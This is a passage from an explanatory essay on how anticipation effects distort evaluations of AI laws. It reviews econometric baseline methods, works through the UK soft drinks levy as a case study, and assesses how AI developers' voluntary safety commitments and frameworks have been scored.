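Some researchers avoid the problem by estimating the effect of a law's announcement and measuring practice before it. This seems the better choice for most questions about AI laws, since the preparations a law prompts are part of what its supporters hoped to achieve. The approach requires a date before which nobody expected the law.

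### An invented example

In an invented example, a group of AI developers receives a practice score from 0 to 100 for how thoroughly they test their models. The average is 20 before a government announces a law, 50 just before the law applies, and 65 once the authorities have begun to enforce it. Over the same period, customers become more demanding, which would have raised the average by 10 points before the law applies and by another 5 afterwards, even without the law.

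| | Before announcement | Eve of application | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the law | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| Score without the law | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Difference due to the law | 0 | 20 | 30 |

The full effect of the law is 30 points. An evaluator who measures the baseline just before the law applies sees a rise of 15 points, subtracts the 5 that customers caused, and finds an effect of 10. The missing 20 points are the anticipation effect, as in the formula (30 − 20 = 10). An evaluator who did not subtract the customers' effect would report 15 points from the late baseline or 45 from the early one.

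The late estimate of 10 is too low for the effect of the decision, but it may be right for what application and enforcement added. That depends on what developers would have done if the government had cancelled the law at the last moment. If they had kept up all their new testing, the score would have been 55 by the end, which would mean that application and enforcement added 10. If they had dropped the testing immediately, the score would have fallen back to 35, for a contribution of 30. Real companies would probably do something in between, because leaving a published framework on a website costs almost nothing, while an expensive testing programme has to be paid for every year.

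To separate the effect of application from that of enforcement, the evaluator would need another measurement just before enforcement begins. Anticipation can distort this baseline too. If a company tidied up its documentation in July 2026 because fines became possible in August, a baseline from 1 August would already include those changes.

If developers had instead rushed out badly tested models before the law applied, the score on the eve might have been 25, 5 points lower than it would have been without the law. The late baseline would then give 65 − 25 − 5 = 35, more than the true effect.

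In practice, evaluators never see the second row of the table. With difference-in-differences, they estimate it from comparison developers that the law does not cover, whose scores in this example would rise by 10 and then by 5. The remedies for anticipation make different assumptions about this missing row and about when developers began to react.

### Moving the baseline back

The simplest remedy is to take the baseline from before anyone reacted. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) sets out the conditions for doing so, and assumes that the evaluator knows δ (delta), the number of periods ahead that people react. If the rule first applies in period g, the baseline is the last unaffected period, g − δ − 1. For example, if a law first applies in 2025 and companies start reacting two years ahead, the baseline year is 2025 − 2 − 1 = 2022. *Difference-in-Differences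 for Policy Evaluation* (2022) calls this "backing up" the analysis and describes it as relatively straightforward.

In the invented example, the covered developers' score rises by 45, from 20 to 65, and the comparison group's rises by 15. The difference is 30, which equals the true effect.

An earlier baseline requires a stronger assumption about trends. The two groups have to move in parallel throughout the period when developers were reacting, as well as after the law applies, which is all a late baseline requires. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that the assumption becomes more demanding as δ grows. If the covered developers would have improved by three points a year more than the others anyway, a baseline one year back would overstate the effect by three points, and a baseline four years back by twelve. The four-year error may be even larger, because AI companies change so much in that time.

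An evaluator can also use companies that the rule reaches later as the comparison group, but only if they are still too far from their own start date to have begun reacting. Under the AI Act, for example, older models have until August 2027 to comply. If developers react two years ahead, they were already preparing those models in August 2025, so the older models are not a valid comparison group for newer ones.

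The method suits a policy with one clear announcement, such as the UK's levy on sugary soft drinks. The AI Act's rules for AI models took shape during long negotiations, and SB 53 kept changing until September 2025, so nobody knows δ for either.

### Modelling what people expected

Malani and Reif try to estimate what happened during the period of anticipation instead of avoiding it. They studied American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. The caps reduce doctors' legal risks, so they might attract doctors to a state. The number of doctors per head in high-risk specialties did rise, but the increase began years before the caps took effect.

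Economists usually take such a pattern as a warning that states may have adopted the policy in response to the trend, or to something else that caused the trend. Malani and Reif argue that doctors may instead have anticipated the caps. The caps generally applied to all industries, and the physicians' lobby had concentrated on other reforms, which makes it less likely that states adopted the caps in response to the trend among doctors. In Pennsylvania, which adopted its cap in January 1997, the two largest local newspapers had published 84 articles mentioning "tort reform" over the previous four years.

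Their model makes the number of doctors in year t depend on the present law and on every expected future one:

yₜ = λ₀dₜ + λ₁E(dₜ₊₁) + λ₂E(dₜ₊₂) + …

Here y is the (logged) number of doctors per head, d is 1 in a year with a cap and 0 in a year without, and E(dₜ₊₁) is what doctors in year t expect for the following year. Each λ (lambda) measures how strongly doctors respond to the law the number of years ahead shown in its subscript. The effect of a permanent cap once it is in force is the sum of all the λs. Two years before it comes in, the effect is the sum from λ₂ onwards, if doctors are certain it is coming.

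Nobody can estimate this equation directly because it has infinitely many terms and expectations can't be observed. Malani and Reif therefore compare several simplifications. In the version they find most credible, ignoring anticipation gives an effect of 1.1%. Allowing for up to four years of anticipation raises it to 1.5%, assuming doctors look no further ahead and always predict correctly. In a third model, a doctor's response shrinks by the same proportion for each additional year into the future, and doctors' forecasts contain no systematic errors. The preferred estimates from this model are 2.2% and 2.6%, at least double the estimate that ignores anticipation.

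The size of this correction is very uncertain. The differences between the models are not statistically significant. The third model also needs a stand-in for expectations, and Malani and Reif prefer later numbers of doctors. When they used earlier numbers instead, the estimate fell to 0.3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also acknowledge that they have no clean test of whether the early rise was anticipation at all.

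The method also needs a lot of data. The study of caps covered 22 years, with two gaps, and included 19 states that adopted caps at different times. None of its estimates was statistically significant when it used less than three years of data on either side of a cap's adoption. By December 2026, the EU's duties on new models had applied for only sixteen months and SB 53 for eleven.

### Setting limits on the answer

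When evaluators do not know who anticipated a policy or how strongly, they can still work out a range for the effect. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (Gong, 2022) does this for a programme that paid teachers to retire early. Teachers who expected it might have put in less effort, lowering their students' results before the programme began.

Gong assumes that the share of people who anticipate the policy is at most p, and that their early response is no larger, in either direction, than the policy's full effect. If the usual estimate is positive, the true effect must then lie between the estimate divided by 1 + p and the estimate divided by 1 − p. In the teachers' case, the usual estimate could be up to 30% too high, but the original conclusion would hold even if about three quarters of the eligible teachers had anticipated the programme.

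In the invented example, where the late estimate is 10 and the true effect is 30, a cap of 50% gives a range of 6.7 to 20, which misses the true effect. A cap of 70% gives 5.9 to 33.3, which includes it. As the cap approaches 100%, the upper limit goes to infinity. A cap near 100% is realistic for frontier AI, since large developers tracked these laws closely and helped draft the EU code, so an evaluator could hardly claim that a third of them were taken by surprise.

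Gong keeps the assumption of parallel trends. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, lets both assumptions fail together, because the data cannot show which of them has failed. If one group pulls ahead before a policy applies, it may be anticipating the policy, or it may have been growing faster all along. The two explanations have opposite implications for the effect:

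effect = estimate + anticipation effect − later difference in trends

In the invented example, the covered developers' score rises by 30 before the law applies and the comparison group's by 10, a gap of 20. The same scores fit at least three explanations of that gap, each implying a different effect. If the whole gap is anticipation, the effect is 10 + 20 − 0 = 30. If the covered developers were already improving faster and would have pulled ahead by another 20 points afterwards without the law, the effect is 10 + 0 − 20 = −10, meaning the law lowered their score. If half the gap is anticipation and half is faster growth that continues, the effect is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10.

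Fenaroli deals with this by asking how badly the assumptions would have to fail to overturn a conclusion. For example, if none of the early gap was anticipation, the conclusion that the law improved practice survives only if the later difference in trends is less than half the earlier one. If half the gap was anticipation, the conclusion survives as long as the later difference is less than twice the earlier one. Readers can then judge which is plausible. The breakdown frontier is the line between the combinations of anticipation and trend difference that preserve a conclusion and those that overturn it.

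A clear announcement date makes that judgement easier. Fenaroli applies the method to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to the American health insurance programme for older people. The president signed it into law in December 2003 and coverage began in January 2006. Any difference in trends before the signing could not be anticipation, so it shows how far the groups ordinarily drift apart. If this drift was no larger between the signing and the start of coverage, any difference beyond it must be anticipation. The estimated range for the anticipation effect was negative, which fits earlier evidence that people put off buying drugs until the insurance would pay. The conclusion that the programme raised spending held as long as later drift was no larger than the largest earlier drift.

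Fenaroli's second application was to a school funding reform in New York City, which followed long litigation and had no clear announcement. She could show how the conclusion weakened as she allowed for more anticipation, but not how much anticipation to expect. AI laws are much more like this reform than like Medicare Part D.

### Testing for earlier trends

Researchers often check the parallel trends assumption by testing whether the two groups moved together before the policy, and carry on if they find no significant difference. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* shows that passing this test is less reassuring than it sounds.

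Roth found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted earlier trends, and could reanalyse 12 of them. For each, he calculated what would happen if the two groups had been drifting apart at a steady rate that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, this drift caused an error larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

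If a policy has no effect and a study takes one measurement before it and an equally precise one after it, steady drift is as likely to produce a significant result before the policy as after it. If the pre-policy test misses the drift half the time, the study will also report a nonexistent effect half the time, ten times the error rate researchers normally accept.

When drift is present, a study passes the test only if random noise hides the drift, and the same noise often pushes the later estimate further from the truth. Roth found that this could roughly double the error for the first period after a policy. Citing an earlier version of his work, Callaway and Sant'Anna advise researchers not to use tests to choose between versions of the parallel trends assumption.

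These tests are even less useful for detecting anticipation. A failed test could reflect either anticipation or ordinary drift, for the reasons Fenaroli gives, and a passed test does not rule anticipation out. Malani and Reif describe two states whose doctors are equally confident that a cap is coming, although only one state adopts it. The number of doctors rises equally in both beforehand, so the earlier trends are parallel and the test does not detect the anticipation. Something similar could have happened with SB 53. A developer that escaped the heavier duties only through the late amendments may have made the same early preparations as the companies that now have those duties, even though it looks like a good comparison company.

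### What works for ten developers

Most of these methods assume a large number of companies, including some that the law does not affect. Frontier AI has about ten developers that matter, and almost all of them sell in the EU. The few that do not, mainly in China, have had to prepare for domestic AI rules, so they are a poor guide to what the others would have done without the AI Act.

With ten companies, one takeover or change of chief executive can noticeably shift the average, and a test of earlier trends would detect only very large differences. The model of expectations cannot be used either, because it relies on many places adopting a policy in different years, and the EU's duties on new models began for every provider on the same day. Gong's range has no useful upper limit if nearly every developer anticipated the law.

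An evaluator can still choose an event and state the choice, which takes no extra work. They can also move the baseline earlier, but without a known anticipation window they should try several dates and report the result for each. SB 53 covers so few companies that an evaluator can date when each developer had reason to expect the law's duties and set that company's baseline accordingly, whereas a study of thousands of doctors has to assume one window for everyone.

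Evaluators can also use the arithmetic in Fenaroli's approach, though not her statistical methods. They first estimate the trend without the law, which for AI will usually have to be a projection because there is no good comparison group. They can then state how the law's estimated effect depends on the share of early improvement that was anticipation. In the invented example, the law's effect was at least 10 points if at least half of the early gap was anticipation and later drift was no larger than earlier drift.

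An evaluator could also ask each company which laws it expects to apply, from when, and what it is doing to prepare. Malani and Reif say that researchers should ideally ask people directly what they expect, and this is much easier with ten developers than with thousands of doctors. Companies have reasons to slant their answers, since one may want to look responsible without being forced and another may want to show that regulation is a burden. They will also remember their past expectations badly, so it is better to ask before a law applies and keep the dated answers. As of December 2026, this is still possible for New York's RAISE Act.

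## How the baseline date changes the answer: the UK soft drinks levy

Research on the UK's tax on sugary soft drinks covers the period from before its announcement until well after it took effect, so the data show how much the choice of baseline matters. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy on 16 March 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare. The levy began on 6 April 2018, the date set by *The Finance Act 2017, Part 2 (Appointed Day No. 2) Regulations 2018*. The penalty rules started on the same day, so, as with SB 53, researchers cannot separate the effect of the rules starting to apply from the effect of enforcement.

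### A tax that companies could avoid

Under the levy, producers and importers pay 24p per litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams. Pure fruit juice, drinks that are at least 75% milk, and drinks from very small producers are exempt however much sugar they contain.

These steps gave companies a strong reason to change their recipes. Cutting a drink's sugar from 10 grams to 7 saves 6p a litre, and cutting it to 4.9 saves the full 24p. Going from 4.9 grams to zero saves nothing more. The makers of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 grams to 4.7, which saved them 48p on every two-litre bottle.

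Companies owed no tax before April 2018, but one that wanted to owe nothing from the first day needed its new recipe in production by then. It had known what sugar level to aim for since 2016, when Accountancy Age's *Budget 2016* (2016) reported both sugar thresholds on the day of the announcement. The article also reported that Osborne had not specified the rates, which the government confirmed in early 2017.

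Companies seem to have reformulated more than the government expected. HM Revenue and Customs's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2016) forecast first-year revenue of £520 million, already allowing for some reformulation. Osborne's successor, Philip Hammond, soon said he was "delighted to announce a reduction in the expected yield of a tax", as Scottish Grocer's *Chancellor confirms figures for added sugar soft drinks in Budget* (2017) reported. HM Treasury's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy comes into effect* (2018) said the forecast had fallen to £240 million by the time the levy began.

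### Two event dates in one model

The main study of recipes is Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. It uses 209,637 observations of soft drinks on three supermarkets' websites, at 85 points in time between September 2015 and February 2019. The researchers measured the share of eligible drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. They counted diet drinks and other low-sugar drinks as eligible, so that a drink stayed in the same group when its maker reformulated it.

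Their method was an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what followed. With two events, the trend can jump or change slope twice. In simplified form, the model is:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃Aₜ(t − a) + β₄Lₜ + β₅Lₜ(t − l)

Here y is the share of drinks above the threshold at time t. A switches from 0 to 1 at the announcement (date a), and L does the same when the levy applies (date l). β₂ and β₄ are the sudden jumps at the two dates, and β₃ and β₅ are the changes in slope. (Scarborough and colleagues modelled the odds of a drink being above the threshold, and allowed for curved trends.)

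The model offers a choice of baselines. The first two terms alone project the trend from before the announcement, as if there had never been a levy. The first four project the trend from between the two dates, which already includes any early reformulation. Scarborough and colleagues used the earlier trend. This is how far the share of drinks above the threshold differed from it, in percentage points:

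| | Share before announcement | 5 May 2016 | 15 February 2018 | 26 May 2018 | 17 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible drinks | 51.7% | −0.1 | −19.5 | −30.7 | −33.8 |
| Branded | 57.9% | −1.1 | −23.8 | −38.3 | −43.5 |
| Supermarket own-brand | 34.8% | +2.5 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −9.4 |
| Exempt drinks | 68.1% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |

By February 2019, the share was 33.8 percentage points lower than the earlier trend predicted. Of that difference, 19.5 points, or 58%, had already appeared by 50 days before the levy took effect. The proportion that came before the levy is probably higher, because companies were reformulating quickly in the last few weeks. An evaluator who took the baseline in mid-February 2018 would have credited the levy with at most the remaining 14.3 points.

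For own-brand drinks, the same evaluator would have concluded that the levy did nothing, or even did slight harm, because the gap from the projected trend shrank from 11.5 points before the levy applied to 9.4 points a year later. Supermarkets had made most of their cuts early, and only 6.9% of their eligible drinks were still above the threshold when the levy began. They had little left to cut, while the projected trend kept falling, which narrowed the gap.

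Exempt drinks serve as a check, because anything other than the levy that was driving sugar down should have affected them too. Scarborough and colleagues ran the same model on these drinks separately and saw little evidence of an effect, but the table shows a 7.9-point fall, almost a quarter of the headline figure. The researchers did not subtract this from the fall for eligible drinks. Doing so leaves 25.9 points, 13.7 of them by February 2018, so just over half of the change would still have come before the levy applied. Subtracting may overcorrect, though, since the levy could also have led companies to change exempt drinks.

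### A baseline twenty months late

Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy on the soft drink marketplace*, followed the levy for longer, but their data begin on 30 November 2017, twenty months after the announcement. They analysed 112,452 observations from one supermarket, Tesco, over 126 weeks. When the levy took effect, the share of eligible drinks below 5 grams jumped by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 12).

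The 8 points are a sudden jump at Tesco alone in April 2018, whereas the 33.8 points are the total distance from an old trend across three supermarkets after almost three years. A closer match for the 8 points is the 11.2 points by which the gap in the larger study grew between mid-February and late May 2018. The studies therefore broadly agree about the spring of 2018, and most of the difference between their headline figures comes from how much of the earlier period each covers. Luick and colleagues explain that most reformulation happened before their data begin.

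Starting the baseline late also distorts the trend. In the winter of 2017–18 companies were rushing to meet a deadline, and a projection from those months assumes they would have kept up that pace without the levy. Luick and colleagues found that improvement slowed after April 2018. Many companies had finished preparing by then, but the slowdown could look like a failure of the levy if it is measured against the earlier rush.

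The amount of early action varies between countries, so the 58% figure can't be used to predict it elsewhere. Before Chile introduced warning labels on food, companies had cut calories, sugar and similar ingredients by an average of only 1%, according to *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods after the implementation of front-of-pack warning labels in Mexico*. In Ireland, which also taxes sugary drinks, companies may have begun reformulating years before the official announcement.

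### Sugar in the shopping

The levy was meant to reduce childhood obesity, which depends on what people drink rather than on how many recipes change. A count of products gives an obscure tonic water the same weight as a leading cola. In *Anticipatory changes in British household purchases of soft drinks*, Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2020) examined the soft drinks that about 22,000 households brought home each week from March 2014 to March 2018, just before the levy took effect. They compared these purchases with the trend before the levy was announced, and used purchases of shampoo, conditioner and liquid soap to allow for general changes in shopping.

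By March 2018, sugar from lower-tier drinks was 38% below the projected trend, a reduction of 4.4 grams per household per week. But sugar from drinks below the 5-gram threshold was 5.7 grams above its trend. Rogers and colleagues suggest that companies had removed just enough sugar from lower-tier drinks to escape the levy, which moved those drinks, with most of their sugar, into the untaxed group. Scarborough and colleagues had found a new cluster of drinks containing 4.5 to 5 grams of sugar.

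Sugar from higher-tier drinks was also 10% above the projected trend. Households were buying less of these drinks than before, but purchases had been falling steeply and now fell less than projected. Most of the difference appeared right after the announcement and did not grow. People may have stocked up before prices or recipes changed, or bought more in defiance. The biggest colas, whose makers had little intention of changing the recipe, dominated this tier.

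Households brought home 1.7% more sugar from all soft drinks, including exempt ones, than projected. So in March 2018 there was no sign yet of the intended benefit, although the levy had already caused about a fifth of eligible drinks to drop below the threshold. The missing benefit may be partly a measurement problem, because the company that supplied the data checked the sugar content of existing products only every six months and could have missed recent changes.

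The same team later added another year of purchases. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, estimated the effect of the announcement, of the levy's application, and of both together. (This is the corrected version of a paper that the authors retracted after discovering that they had weighted the data wrongly.) For sugar purchased, they found:

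| | Announcement: March 2018 against the trend before March 2016 | Application: March 2019 against the trend before April 2018 | Both: March 2019 against the trend before March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-tier drinks | +10.8% | −49.3% | −42.6% |
| Lower-tier drinks | −37.5% | −75.8% | −87.8% |
| All soft drinks | +1.4% | −4.3% | −2.7% |

The late baseline understates the effect for lower-tier drinks because it leaves out the early fall. It overstates the effect for higher-tier drinks and for the total because purchases before the levy were above the old trend, which makes the measured fall larger. The confidence intervals for the two totals overlap (−6.1% to −2.4%, and −4.5% to −0.8%), so the difference between them could be partly chance.

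The lower-tier figures also show that extending a trend from a period of anticipation can produce impossible values. Purchases of these drinks were falling so fast before the levy applied that the projection dropped below zero shortly before the study ended. Rogers and colleagues therefore had to use the last week in which the projection was still positive.

The levy looks far more successful without a projection. Households brought home an average of 364 grams of sugar a week in soft drinks in the two years before the announcement and 307 grams in the year after the levy applied, a fall of 16%. The 2.7% estimate is much smaller because purchases of the most sugary drinks were already declining. The total also includes milk and fruit juice, and only about a third of its sugar originally came from drinks that the levy could cover.

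Data on purchases for the home leave out drinks from cafés, vending machines and school canteens. *Estimated changes in free sugar consumption one year after the UK soft drinks industry levy came into force*, which used a survey of what people consumed, found a larger reduction in sugar, of about 3 grams a day for children, compared with roughly half a gram per person per day in the purchase data. The paper suggests that drinks bought outside the home may account for much of the difference.

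### Was the early baseline early enough?

The purchase studies have two years of weekly data from before the announcement. The study of recipes has only seven monthly observations, from September 2015 to March 2016, and projects their trend forward almost three years, so a small error in the slope would change the estimated effect a lot. If sugar had been on course to fall by half a percentage point a month faster than the estimated trend, the levy's effect would be about 16 points instead of 34.

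Scarborough and colleagues calculated the published confidence interval, 33.3 to 34.4, by comparing the range for the observed share with a single projected value, as if they knew exactly what would have happened without the levy. The interval is therefore far too narrow as a guide to the levy's effect. Still, the projected trend would have to be wrong by about one point a month to remove the effect entirely, which seems unlikely for a trend that was almost flat overall.

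Companies may also have started before March 2016. On 22 October 2015 Public Health England, a government health agency, recommended a tax or levy to raise the price of high-sugar products by at least 10–20%, as Management in Practice's *PHE recommend 10-20% sugar tax* (2015) reported. Only two of the seven monthly observations come before that date.

There are good reasons not to treat the recommendation as the announcement. According to Natural Products Online, Prime Minister David Cameron had said the week before that he didn't "see a need for a sugar tax", and Scottish Grocer's *Soft drink firms are ready for April* (2018) still described Osborne's decision as a surprise. A company reading about a 10–20% price increase could not have guessed that 4.9 grams would be the target, but it could have concluded that less sugar would be safer.

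Some companies were already cutting sugar before the levy was announced in March 2016. In the announcement speech, Osborne praised the squash brand Robinsons for recently removing added sugar from its cordials, and Sainsbury's, Tesco and the Co-op for promising reductions, according to New Food's *Osborne announces sugar levy on the soft drinks industry*. Sugar levels in own-brand drinks were also falling by then. In their later study, Rogers and colleagues suggest that fear of a tax, along with shoppers' growing concern about their health, may have contributed to the earlier decline in purchases of high-sugar drinks. If so, the pre-announcement trend already includes part of the levy's effect, and 2.7% is too low.

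*The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe* (Leibinger, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tried to allow for anticipation by treating 2015 as the first affected year. It compared the UK with a mix of eight European countries that had no soft drink tax, weighted to match the UK's earlier trend. By 2022, the average soft drink sold in the UK contained 1.7 grams less sugar per 100 ml than the comparison predicted. The estimated gap was already 0.17 grams in 2015, which could be early anticipation or an unrelated difference between the countries. Moving the start to 2016 changed the results only slightly and did not clearly show which year was right.

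That stability is reassuring. The levy's effect on recipes was large enough to remain clear despite a year's uncertainty about when the effect began, though this does not establish when companies first reacted. An effect on purchases of only 2–3% is much more sensitive to the assumed trend.

### What AI evaluators do not have

Food labels list sugar in the same unit for every drink, and 5 grams meant the same thing in 2019 as in 2015. No comparable unit exists for how carefully a developer tests an AI model. Even with soft drinks, less precise measures cause confusion. HM Treasury's press release says over 50% of manufacturers reduced sugar, but the minister quoted in it refers to more than half of all soft drinks, which is a different claim.

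Scarborough and colleagues also had a large market to study. In a typical week, the six supermarkets in their wider dataset listed almost 2,900 eligible products, and HM Revenue and Customs estimated that the UK had 300 soft drink producers. One company's recipe change could not move the average very far, but a change by one developer can when there are only ten frontier developers. The developers' published frameworks may also stay the same for months, so checking them every week would add little.

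Fruit juice and milk drinks were an imperfect comparison group, but they were sold in the same shops to the same shoppers as the taxed drinks. Evaluations of the AI Act have no similar comparison group among frontier developers.

The soft drink researchers were also lucky. Their own system for collecting supermarket data has run continuously only since November 2017, and they had planned to start their analysis later. They could go back to 2015 because they bought data from Brandview, a commercial firm that had been recording product information from supermarket websites. Without that data, the main study of recipes would have had the same late baseline as the Tesco study. Brandview could keep its record because supermarkets publish the sugar content of what they sell, whereas no outside firm could have kept a similar record of the tests that AI companies run internally.

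## Measuring what developers did before they were obliged to

Evaluators of AI laws have only a handful of scoring exercises to work with, in which researchers graded what developers had published against a list of questions. The earliest dates from June 2023, five weeks before the first White House pledge. Any of them can serve as a baseline for a later event if its questions match what the law requires and researchers can ask them again in the same way afterwards.

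### Turning a pledge into questions

In the White House commitments, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children, but the text doesn't specify how much would be enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed attempt to score all sixteen signatories despite that. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the pledge's own wording. The commitment on research into societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

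Copying the words keeps scorers from inventing promises that companies never made, but the words are still vague, so each indicator also needs a written criterion. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and publish evidence that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion.

Whether a company passes can depend on how strict the criterion is. The signatories promised to help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI, and Wang and colleagues required a lasting initiative that covered all four. No company passed. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers judged that it dealt only with capabilities. OpenAI would have passed under a looser criterion. All sixteen companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for safety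 standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. That indicator is useless as a baseline for a later law because the score is already 100% and cannot rise.

The researchers accepted as evidence only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. They collected the main documents by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for more.

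Two of them scored every company on every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. This sounds high, but two people answering yes or no at random would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

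Companies passed 53% of the indicators in the final scores. If each scorer said yes about that often, chance agreement would be 50.2%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, would then be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51. If the team had settled all 117 disagreements in the companies' favour, the average score would have been 24 percentage points higher than if it had settled them all against the companies.

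### One snapshot at the end of 2024

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

The scores cannot show whether the pledges worked, or whether they worked best for those who signed first, because there is no earlier measurement for comparison. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators at the end of 2024, but it might have satisfied 24, or only five, before it signed.

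The search also mixed the periods before and after the pledge. The automated queries covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so they could pick up more than six months of activity from before the first signatures. This is reasonable for checking whether companies were doing what they had promised. To find out whether the promise changed anything, an evaluator would have to sort the evidence by date. But the published source list often gives only a year, and a document from 2023 could date from before or after the first signatures in July.

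The gap between the two groups of signatories is more likely to reflect the kind of company that signed early. The groups signed less than two months apart, and both had over fifteen months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledge better. Inflection's score of 36.7% supports this, because the company signed in July but scored below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%, and all were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

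Another problem is that a company scored zero whenever the researchers found too little public evidence, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its model weights carefully, kept its methods secret for security reasons, and received the same score as a company that did nothing.

The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The detailed scores show that the difference comes from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues did not consider a frontier developer and so gave all three points by default. With those points, the companies earned 11 out of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Without them, they earned 8, or 16.7%. It would be better to leave Palantir out altogether, which gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%.

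Default points also raise overall scores. Palantir has 14 of the 30 points, but seven of them are defaults, three for weights and four for watermarking sounds and images that its main models do not generate. Counting only the 23 indicators that apply to Palantir lowers its score from 47% to 30%. Defaults can also produce a false decline in a comparison over time. Anthropic received the same four watermarking points because it made no audio or image models. If it launched one without watermarking, it would lose points and appear to have stopped watermarking, although it had never done so.

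Despite these faults, the scores are a usable baseline for laws that came later. They describe the sixteen companies seven months before the EU's model duties began and a year before California's SB 53 applied. Wang and colleagues published their criteria, sources and reasons for each score, so another team could repeat the scoring. They also recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a pledge, partly to show which actions the companies would not have taken without it.

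### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to score, because each signatory promised a specific document by February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's index lists the other two as partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework before Seoul, seven later published one.

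Most of the companies published their frameworks around the deadline. METR's index listed the same twelve companies in March 2025, although xAI's framework was still a draft, so at most twelve met the February deadline. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven appeared between January and March of that year. Three were older than the Seoul commitments, which leaves at most two for the seven months between the summit and the end of 2024. This timing is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published, but it does not show that they changed how they tested models.

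The count then stayed at twelve. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives that figure for May 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that November that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not kept their promise. An evaluator who used the number of frameworks as the outcome would find no effect from either the start of the EU duties in August 2025 or the signing of SB 53 that September.

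The frameworks' contents are better evidence of whether signatories kept their promises on intolerable risk and on halting development or deployment. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

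The share of signatories that kept their promise is therefore 60% if any framework counts, 45% if it must have capability thresholds, and 30% if it must have all three elements. The 30% figure may be too low, since a company can define intolerable risk without referring to a model's capabilities. But an evaluator has to choose one of these definitions before the law applies and keep to it afterwards.

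Other elements are more common. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine cover the timing of tests, and seven cover the need to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

A yes-or-no count can hide large differences in how thorough the frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, with less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

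The results for accountability depend on how it is measured. METR found it in all twelve frameworks, so by that measure a law had nothing left to improve. Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve and found that seven scored zero on internal audit, and that the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. A law that made companies appoint such executives would clearly raise the graded scores but would not change METR's count.

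Neither measure shows whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers usually report such results. Their scores are also based on the frameworks alone. They rank Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety work, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. G42's score, the third highest, also needs some caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework.

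### Repeated scores with changing questions

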